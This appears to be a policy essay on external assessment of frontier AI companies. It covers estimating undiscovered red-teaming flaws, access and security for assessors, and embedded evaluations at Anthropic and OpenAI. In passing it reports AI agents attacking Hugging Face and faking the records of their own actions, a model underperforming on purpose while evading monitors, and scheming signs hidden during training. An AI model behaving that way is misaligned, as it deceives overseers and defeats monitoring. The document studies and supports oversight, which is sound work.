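The set of problems changes whenever the developer fixes something or supplies a new checkpoint. Say there are 100 problems, and the internal team finds 40 and fixes 20 of them before the outsiders arrive. The outsiders find a quarter of the remaining 80, which is 20, and 5 of those are on the internal list. Using all 40 internal findings gives an estimate of 160. The right calculation counts only the 20 that the outsiders could still have found, and gives 80. Biologists have "open population" models for animals that are born, die or move away, but it's easier to keep the AI model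 unchanged for a few days.

AI testers also have to decide what counts as one problem. Two jailbreaks with different wording might exploit the same weakness. If the people comparing the lists miss half of the 10 matches, the estimate doubles to 200. They should group attacks by weakness before counting them, using rules both sides agreed on before testing.

Some findings may not be real. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful request. Such pattern-matching tools catch about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless answers. If 5% of attacks succeed, only about 14% of the reported successes are real. False findings can also inflate the estimate of unseen problems. In the earlier example, the lists had 40 and 25 findings, with 10 in common. If each list includes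 10 false findings that don't match anything on the other, removing them lowers the estimated total to 30 × 15 / 10 = 45 and the estimated number of unseen problems from 45 to 10.

### Evidence from software inspection

The method has a long but mixed record in software. Briand and colleagues' 1997 study used requirements documents that professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had inspected. The researchers could check the estimates against an independent count of the defects, such as 29 in a 17-page specification for a cash machine. They tried several versions of the method on every possible group of two inspectors, three inspectors and so on.

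The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough to use. The best version for three inspectors had a median error of more than 27%. With four or five, the best versions allowed for some defects being harder to find than others and had median errors between 5% and 16%. The researchers warn that underestimates may do more harm than overestimates, because people stop looking too soon.

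In the 1998 study, the basic formula also produced no result for 29% of 66 pairs of inspectors. It divides by zero when two inspectors have no findings in common.

This is awkward for AI developers, who would naturally compare two lists, one internal and one external. A better design is to record each tester's findings individually, as long as the testers work separately. Briand and colleagues recommend an estimator called the jackknife for four inspectors. In its simplest form, it multiplies the number of problems that only one tester found by (k − 1) / k, where k is the number of testers, and adds the result to the number of known problems. If four testers find 55 different problems and 32 of those were found by only one tester, the estimated total is 55 + 32 × 3/4 = 79.

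Other researchers found the same tendency towards low estimates. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute it to assumptions that software doesn't fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience, which AI developers don't have yet. Even in software, most research tested the method rather than using it on real projects, according to Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

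### How often people find the same flaw

Google and Mozilla test their own browsers and also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers 25,358 valid reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 on Firefox. Outsiders sent in 12,221 of the Chromium reports and 1,837 of the Firefox ones.

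| Share of flaws that someone else found again | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Versions released to the public | 8.63% | 9.27% |
| Development versions | 4.26% | 12.37% |

These figures count duplicates between any two people, including two outsiders, so they don't measure the overlap between internal and external teams. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Chromium, comes a little closer. It found that 20% of outsiders' reports of low-severity flaws were duplicates, compared with 10% of internal ones, though the original report could have come from either group.

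Insiders and outsiders also found different kinds of flaws. In public versions of Chromium, 43% of the flaws that Google's staff found by hand involved programs reading or writing outside their allotted memory, compared with 22% of outsiders' flaws. Outsiders reported more problems in the user interface. This is good evidence for bringing in outsiders, and it suggests that blind testing might waste less time than developers fear. But such specialisation makes the formula's estimate too high.

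AI teams might well repeat each other more often than these browser testers do. People seldom report a browser flaw again after the developers have fixed it, and half of the Chromium issues had a fix within eight days. However, two teams attacking an unchanged model could keep finding the same weakness.

### Use in AI red-teaming

A search of research papers from 2025 onwards found none that used this method to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered in an AI model, though one search can't rule out that somebody has tried. In the only match, *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an AI agent had to estimate how many unique documents a set of sources contained, and it named the method but used a simpler calculation. Measures of red-teaming generally describe what testers found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance,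 reports six measures, including how quickly the system finds confirmed flaws and how severe and new they are, but none estimates how many remain.

Before trying to estimate the total number of problems, developers could measure how many of the known ones blind outsiders find. If the outsiders find 10 of 40, they have roughly a one-in-four chance of finding a problem of that kind. Knowing this helps the developer interpret failed searches, which in Kaur's framework are informative only if the searchers would probably have found the problem had it existed. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular weakness exists. If these outsiders look for it and fail to find it, the chance falls only to about 43%. If they had found 36 of the 40 known problems, it would fall to about 9%. Both figures are optimistic, since a weakness that the internal team has also missed is probably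 harder to find than those on its list.

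## Deciding what access outsiders need and securing it

Outsiders can also miss a problem because they lack access to the part of the system that contains it. Someone who can only type questions into a finished product can't tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or is refusing to show it. Testing a version that never refuses would show which is true, but that version would also be useful to a criminal. Developers and assessors can agree on access more easily if they start from the question the assessor has to answer, rather than argue about how "deep" access should go.

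For each row of the coverage map, the assessor can write down the conclusion they hope to reach, then list everything else that could explain the same result. If a model fails a hacking test, it may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, a filter may have cut off its answer, the tester's software may have been poor, or the model may have failed on purpose. Turning off the filters rules out one of these explanations, and reading the model's reasoning helps with some of the others. If a kind of access wouldn't rule anything out, the assessor doesn't need it. Brundage and colleagues similarly want access to be proportional to an audit's scope and the level of assurance it offers.

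In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into three levels. With black-box access, the assessor sends prompts and reads answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further on the assessor's own data). White-box access is full access to those workings. Each level comes with a matching amount of information about the model. They suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box for significant jumps in capability, and white-box for step changes or for releases that depend on the result. They believe the levels match three standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

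The levels are useful shorthand, but they bundle things that an assessor may need separately. Someone checking whether a filter works needs to see the filter's decisions but not the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A contract should therefore list each item the assessor needs.

### What each kind of access shows

| Access | What assessors can find | What they can't show without it | What it exposes |
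|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | How the system treats ordinary users | That users get the system the developer tested | Nothing that customers can't already see |
| Early version through an online interface | Dangerous abilities before release | Anything in time to change the release | Unreleased abilities and launch plans |
| Version without refusals or filters | What the model can do if its safeguards fail | Whether a refusal hides an ability | A powerful tool for anyone who steals the login |
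| Visible reasoning | Signs that the model misunderstood, refused or held back | Why the model gave a poor answer | Material for training a copycat model |
| Fine-tuning and internals | Abilities and hidden triggers that prompting misses | How much more an expert could get out of the model | Design secrets and, at worst, the model itself |
| Training data and intermediate checkpoints | What the model may have learned, and when a bad habit appeared | Whether later training removed a habit or hid it | Methods that competitors could copy |
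| Safeguard details and logs | Which safeguard stopped an attack, and what monitoring missed | Whether the system has one working safeguard or several | A guide to getting past the safeguards, and users' data |
| Documents and staff | Weak evidence, and practices nobody wrote down | Whether staff follow the written process | Business plans, legal problems and private concerns |

Testing only the public product comes too late, and it may also give the assessor too few runs for a reliable estimate, because companies limit how many requests a customer can send.

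Seeing a model's reasoning helps assessors, but they can't fully trust it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR result in which monitors caught 52% of bad behaviour on average without seeing the model's reasoning, and 80% when they could see it. The paper also reports that, because of a technical error at Anthropic, rewards in 8% of training episodes depended partly on the written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI found that when Astra was prompted to underperform on purpose, it could do so in ways that escaped even monitors built to catch this. If an assessor reads the reasoning and sees no sign of deliberate underperformance, that is some evidence against it but doesn't rule it out.

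Access to the probabilities behind a model's answers can save assessors a lot of testing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate token a probability. Suppose it gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a 30% chance. An assessor with access to the probabilities can read that figure directly. Without them, the assessor has to ask the question repeatedly, and even after 100 attempts the estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The method works less well for long answers, because a right answer can be worded in many ways. Developers hesitate to share the probabilities because they can also help an outsider work out the model's size and architecture.

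With deeper access, assessors can inspect and change the model's internals. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes techniques such as erasing a concept from the model's internal representations to see whether its behaviour changes, and looking for patterns that reveal a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. It also describes a useful compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which assessors can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. Assessors most need fine-tuning access when users will also be able to fine-tune the model, either because the developer sells fine-tuning as a service or because anyone can download the model.

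Intermediate checkpoints can reveal behaviour that the final model no longer shows. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. Signs of scheming can increase during training and then vanish if the model learns to describe its plans in innocent terms. Checkpoints are fairly easy to share, because the developer can offer them through the same kind of interface as any other model while training continues. Training material is more sensitive, but mainly when shared in bulk, so a random sample may be enough.

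Logs are evidence only if they are complete and genuine. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They also found agents using techniques to fake the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. Assessors may therefore need to test the monitoring system as well as read its logs.

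Developers may share as little as a bare statement, as when OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own, or as much as full internal reports and transcripts. The fuller records would let an assessor judge whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test. However, companies worry that once they share such records, a court could order their disclosure. A US federal court made Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Interviews carry a different risk for managers because employees may mention concerns they haven't raised internally, but that is also a good reason to hold them.

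### One claim at three levels of access

Suppose a developer claims that its model won't help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer could mean that the model lacks the knowledge to help, or that safeguards stop it from answering. The invented numbers below illustrate how the conclusion changes with access.

At the first level, assessors have only the finished product. If they send 300 dangerous requests and get no useful answers, they can report only that their team failed to get help with those requests. They can't say whether the model has the knowledge to answer them. They also can't say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of attackers' requests would succeed, because that would require a random sample of those requests, and real attackers choose their wording to get round the safeguards.

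At the second level, the assessors get a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with the filters off and the reasoning visible. They send the same 300 requests, and experts judge that 210 of the answers would help a novice. The assessors can now report that the model is able to help and that the developer's claim depends entirely on its safeguards. If only six answers had been judged helpful, the claim would look much stronger. Even then, the assessors should write "we could not get substantial help from the model", because better prompting or fine-tuning might have produced more.

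At the third level, the assessors can also switch each safeguard on or off, see its decisions and read the logs. They write 300 disguised requests, and with the filter off, the model refuses 285 of them and gives dangerous answers to the other 15. In a separate test, the filter catches 90% of dangerous answers. If the model's refusals and the filter failed independently, one or two of the 300 requests (0.5%) would get through. With both switched on, six (2%) get through, because some of the disguises that get past the model also get past the filter.

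With a 2% success rate, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. If the company bans the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 10% until the attacker opens another account. The logs show whether the bans happen. The assessors can now give readers a much more useful conclusion than "all 300 requests failed": the model is able to help, its safeguards stop about 98% of disguised requests of this type, and the protection depends heavily on quick bans.

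### What each side stands to lose

Developers have good reasons to be cautious about giving outsiders access. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and someone who learns how the company trained it may be able to build a similar one. A version that doesn't refuse harmful requests could help a dishonest assessor, or someone who stole the assessor's password, carry out a cyberattack. Assessors who work for several developers may accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

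Many assessors are small organisations that may struggle to defend themselves against a foreign intelligence service. A developer with excellent security can still lose secrets through a partner with poor security, and every partner adds to the risk. If ten assessors each have a 3% chance per year of losing a login to an attacker, the chance that at least one does in a given year is 26%. Stolen logins are one of the most common ways into an organisation's systems, and leaked keys can stay valid for months.

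Assessors have an equally serious worry that a refusal can hide a failure. A developer could grant 19 requests out of 20, refuse the one that would have revealed a broken monitor, and truthfully describe itself as very open. Most refusals probably have ordinary explanations, but an assessor who can't see the developer's files can't tell whether a refusal protects a trade secret or conceals a bad result.

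Limited access also tends to make a model look safer than it is, because testers miss some of its abilities. The assessor's name then appears on a reassuring result that they had no proper chance to disprove. If the model later causes harm, the public will reasonably ask why the assessor found nothing, and blaming the company for restricting access will sound weak unless the original report mentioned the restriction.

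These worries conflict less than they seem to. Developers mostly fear what could happen to sensitive material after they share it, so they can often meet a request by changing the conditions of access. For example, a developer that won't email a document to an assessor may let them read it in a locked room.

### Access parity and later requests

A good rule for settling any remaining disputes is access parity, which means that assessors get the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar risk work. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues use internal risk-assessment staff or senior alignment researchers as the comparison, depending on the job. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outsiders roughly this kind of access.

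Giving external assessors the same access as the developer's own risk team makes it easier to settle what they should see. People can disagree about whether an assessor needs the monitoring logs, and the developer has an interest in the answer, but it is easy to check whether its risk team can read them. If the team can, the developer has already decided that people doing this work should see them. An assessor whose contract bars them from joining a competitor for a year may even be less likely to spread secrets than an employee who is free to leave for one.

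The parity rule has weaknesses. If a company keeps its own safety staff away from training data, parity keeps outsiders away from it too. A developer could also compare the assessor with a junior employee who sees very little, so the contract should name the job that sets the standard. Some assessors need less access than parity would give them, such as a red-teamer attacking the public product, who has no reason to read board minutes.

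No contract can predict everything an assessor will need, because unexpected findings raise new questions. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers grant later requests for relevant information by default, and that they refuse only for a specific reason, which they share with the assessor. A workable procedure needs a little more than that:

1. The assessor states in writing what they want, which question it would answer, and what they couldn't conclude without it.
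2. A named person decides. This shouldn't be the manager of the team whose work the assessor is checking.
3. The decision comes by a fixed deadline, and silence counts as a refusal. In a one-week engagement, the deadline should be one working day. In a longer one, three might be reasonable.
4. A refusal gives its reasons in writing and offers the closest safe alternative, such as a redacted copy, a supervised reading, or a test that the developer's engineers run on the assessor's instructions.
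5. The assessor can appeal once, to the senior executive responsible for safety.
6. The final report lists the refusals and late answers that affected its conclusions, and marks the claims that the assessor couldn't check.

The last step makes the others more effective, because a developer will think harder about declining a request if it knows readers will see "the company declined to provide the filter's error rates." If even naming the item would reveal a secret, the report can describe it in general terms. The developer's liaison should keep a running list of requests and answers, so nobody has to reconstruct it from emails in the final week.

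### How to secure the access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has studied how developers can give outsiders access safely. Its paper, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), draws on three online workshops held between October and December 2025 and on consultations with individual experts. The 39 experts who took part included AI engineers, evaluators, red-teamers and security specialists, and some of the 39 worked for frontier developers. Google supported the project. The study covered only closed models, whose weights the public can't download, and left out access by government regulators and law enforcement.

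The researchers rated how much each type of access contributes to threats such as model theft, tampering and stolen logins. A "High" rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. They found the ability to change a model's internals the most dangerous and rated it High for tampering, bypassing safeguards, real-world misuse and access that continues after it should have ended. Sending prompts and seeing evaluation results carried the lowest overall risk.

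Even so, sending prompts got a High rating for jailbreaks. Developers hire red-teamers to find jailbreaks, and once a product is public, every customer can look for them. A developer using these ratings should therefore ask how much the assessor adds to the existing risk.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical. Many of their examples come from ordinary security failures, not outside assessments. The example closest to an outside assessment is from February 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The ratings are a reasonable checklist, but they don't measure how often assessors leak secrets.

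The RUSI researchers' first main recommendation is that developers, assessors and policymakers agree on common terms for levels of access and match those levels to the purpose of each test. Common terms are needed because current definitions differ. The researchers take their three levels from the taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues, but they put a model's raw reasoning under grey-box access, while the original puts it under black-box. Two companies could therefore sign contracts for "black-box access" and expect different things.

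They also want shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending access. Assessors should ask only for what their work requires, and both sides should learn from cybersecurity specialists and agree in advance how to respond to a leak. They want the industry to collect evidence from real engagements, share information about incidents and revise the ratings as it learns more. This would help establish how often leaks happen.

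The study makes developers responsible for technical controls, while developers and assessors share responsibility for contract terms and most procedures. Many of the controls are already routine elsewhere:

- **Company-managed devices.** The assessor works on a laptop that the developer owns and can lock remotely, so sensitive files don't sit on a small organisation's network.
- **Least privilege.** Each person can reach only the systems their task requires. Most assessors can have read-only access, and the few who need to alter a model can work on an isolated copy.
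- **Logging.** The system records who opened what, which helps the developer spot a stolen login or an assessor straying outside the agreed scope.
- **Vetting.** The developer or a government body checks people's backgrounds before they see the most sensitive material.
- **Secure rooms.** European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms at the bank and have read-only access to its systems. Visitors to some secure US government facilities hand over their phones.
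- **Limits on what leaves the site.** In American patent cases, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies away. Some research centres that hold health data check every result before a researcher can remove it.

Some of these controls can interfere with the assessment. Logging, for instance, may show the developer what the assessor is testing. SecureBio's secret test questions would lose their value if the people training the next model could read them in a log. The developer's security staff should hold the logs, and the model's builders shouldn't have access to them. Whoever checks notes before they leave should look for agreed types of secret and have no power to hold back an embarrassing finding.

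Strict controls also take time. If vetting takes two weeks and testing takes one, the developer has to start vetting before the model is ready. Escorts and secure rooms make sense for weights, training methods and details of dangerous failures, but not for a system prompt that the developer intends to publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest that only part of an audit team should see some of the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The rest of the team then has to trust those members' account, so at least two people should see anything the conclusion depends on.

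Technology such as secure enclaves may eventually reduce the need for locked rooms. An enclave is a protected area of a computer that can process data without revealing it to the people using the machine, so an assessor could use one to run secret questions on a secret model. These tools need to become more efficient and easier to use, and enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site work the preferred format but thought it unfeasible at the time. A year later, METR carried out a three-week pilot at Anthropic.

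Outsiders' logins should expire automatically on an agreed date. The developer should also check for forgotten accounts, collect any loaned laptops and confirm that the assessor has deleted what the contract requires. If a retest is due later, issuing new logins is safer than leaving the old ones open.

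## Placing assessors inside the company

Outsiders have mostly tested AI models remotely, through an online interface and before release. This works much better for questions about the model itself than for questions about the company. A biologist can check from anywhere whether the model's advice on a failed experiment is good. But if a developer has software that watches its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves), a remote tester can't easily tell whether the software covers every agent or whether anyone reads its alerts.

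In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in the developer's offices. Nobody had tried this at a leading AI company before March 2026. By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced longer programmes, on quite different terms.

### When to work on site

The best reason for assessors to work on site is that a copy of a company's systems may not match the original. A developer could rebuild part of its monitoring for a remote tester. But engineers keep changing the real system as models get new tools and permissions, and the tester would struggle to check that the copy was still accurate. Charnock and colleagues suggest in their paper on embedded assessments that keeping the copy up to date could be more work for the developer than hosting an assessor.

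Sensitive material may also be safer on the developer's own machines, because attackers target assessors too. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

On-site assessors can also ask the engineer who built a system why it gave a strange result, and compare what a document describes with what people do. If an incident happens while they are there, they already know the systems and have contracts and logins in place. They can then test any fix under real working conditions.

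All this takes time on both sides, and visitors may overhear secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues note that much of the preparation resembles what a company does for any new employee. They expect the burden to be heavier for assessors, who are few and may have to take people off pre-release testing.

On-site work makes sense when the assessment depends on the company's live systems or people, or when the evidence is too sensitive to send out. Remote work is usually better for capability tests and for attacks on the public product, because testers can use their own tools and the developer has less chance to watch them plan.

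Charnock and colleagues would start with how the company monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls limit those agents, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they behave as their developers intend. To assess the monitoring, assessors would need to know how much of the agents' activity it covers, how reliably it flags harmful behaviour, and whether staff review the flags properly.

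### Three short engagements

METR carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in early 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming a subset of the company's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and METR published an account on March 26. The exercise showed that a developer could give an outsider this much access and get useful results. It couldn't show much about Anthropic's risk management as a whole, because one person had examined part of one safeguard.

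The second was an investigation at OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research arrived on the evening of July 29 for a planned two days. They wrote a report, and OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 to clear up questions about how it had put the data together. They noted in their second report that the data was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back on August 15 and 16 and gave them a much larger dataset.

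By the end, the assessors had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. During the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, so if they had left for good on July 31, they would have worked from less than a quarter of the final set of transcripts.

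The investigators used about $400,000 of free credit for running OpenAI's models. Most of the transcripts were far too long to read, so they had AI agents search and summarise them, and these agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying but say they can't rule it out. Such an investigation should use another company's model for at least some of the analysis, if the developer allows it.

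The investigators also couldn't question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and they couldn't search the company's infrastructure for data themselves. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. However, the investigators could describe the terms they worked under, and they stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions unless they noted it.

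The third engagement overlapped with the second. From July 21 to August 11, one METR employee and one Redwood employee tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the pair had access to the company's code, the monitors' configuration and internal documents, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. The pair gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

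The public got much less. Reuters reported on the news site CNA that the terms allowed the two organisations to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the organisations couldn't independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI staff accompanied the testers on site, and the laptops the testers used never left the building. The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI both found previously unidentified weaknesses in internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. They had also assessed the system as it stood on July 21, when OpenAI was already expanding it, so readers of the summary have to rely on OpenAI's account of the newer version.

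Within a few weeks, the same company agreed to the disclosure of redactions in one engagement but not in the other. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in the future.

### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, quoted unnamed people as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

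On October 15, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Its stated aim was to narrow the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company itself understands. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

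- **First tier:** Evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights afterwards.
- **Second tier:** Evaluators get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public.
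- **Third tier:** Evaluators get employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second tier. METR is the only one here so far.

Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly disagree with those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

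CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to assessors. UA.News instead lists these as material Anthropic may remove from reports. The difference matters because assessors can still take into account what they have seen but can't publish. Keeping customer data from them seems easy to justify, but withholding model architecture could be a problem if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read.

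Anthropic can reasonably trust an evaluator with more as they work together, and METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. But first-tier evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish, so if one publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the work is unfinished or Anthropic withheld permission. Anthropic could fix this by letting every evaluator announce when a review has ended and whether Anthropic has approved the report.

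METR published two results of its high-access work on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So METR was able to disagree publicly with Anthropic on a question in which the company had an interest.

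According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

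Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both documents. That sounds much broader than the "narrowly defined" redactions it had announced in October, though the two sides may have agreed on the terms for this work before then. The absence of a veto protects METR's conclusions but doesn't let readers check them. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they have to trust its judgement about the rest.

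### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's commitment in September by promising assessors employee-like access. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the terms at length, and they differ a great deal:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
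| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run; a second assessment, of monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope |
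| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and researchers | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models; about eight more weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

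(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model gets rewards for good results.)

Apollo's assessment has the clearest design. It will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess.

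Goodfire's work is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, because Goodfire adds skills that OpenAI wants and reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Zvi compares it to contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI may well benefit from the help, but the public shouldn't count it as a check on the company.

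None of the four has anything like an employee's access. Employees can read the company's Slack messages and take questions to colleagues, but the assessors can't use Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, although a former employee describes the pledge as one of continued access. The four assessments also don't cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though checking this was a large part of Amodei's case for embedding evaluators.

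Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is the harshest criticism of the programme. It reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams, and that it can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. It also says that nobody has defined the "deep access" Goodfire is due to receive. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's main points come from the published terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October.

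OpenAI replies that it developed its procedures with the assessors' input, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality and the independence of the work. It points out that the industry has no standard for embedded assessments yet, and calls these assessments initial. It presents them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which AI companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. Zvi finds this plausible, but notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

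Nathan Calvin, one of the critics he quotes, calls METR's part extremely narrow but considers the four collaborations a reasonable first step. That seems right. A narrow assessment with a fixed end date can answer its own question well, and Apollo's six people are as many as METR has at Anthropic. But OpenAI promised employee-like access and hasn't provided it.

### What employees may tell assessors

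Asking the people who work with a system every day is often the quickest way to find a weakness. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to METR, while OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak with.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, since engineers can be wrong about systems they don't run. But asking OpenAI to confirm a claim may reveal who made it. If an engineer tells Apollo that nobody reviews a certain kind of alert, and Apollo can't find proof elsewhere, it has to ask OpenAI before publishing the claim. OpenAI may then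 be able to guess the source if only a few approved people have spoken to Apollo.

A dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers makes this more serious. According to Zvi, they had been closely involved with METR's report on Hugging Face, and the company said it fired them for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. He doesn't say whether the dismissals were justified.

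The three researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in the week he left, he saw external auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already publicly committed to giving assessors continued, employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

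These accounts are compatible, since the researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule and also be right about the programme. Employers need to be able to punish real leaks, and whether dismissal was justified depends on what the three shared and what they had permission to share. But other employees will notice the risk, whoever was right. An engineer who isn't sure what they may tell an assessor will probably say less, and the assessor can't easily tell whether the answer is complete.

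A developer can reduce this problem before the assessors arrive by giving employees a short written list of what they mustn't share and stating that they may discuss anything else relevant to the agreed scope. Assessors should be able to choose whom they interview and hold the interviews without a manager present. The company could also promise not to discipline anyone who answers an assessor's question in good faith, and name a lawyer for employees to consult in doubtful cases. The promise would cover an employee who told an assessor about an unread alert, but not one who passed documents to a journalist.

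### Can six people cover a large laboratory?

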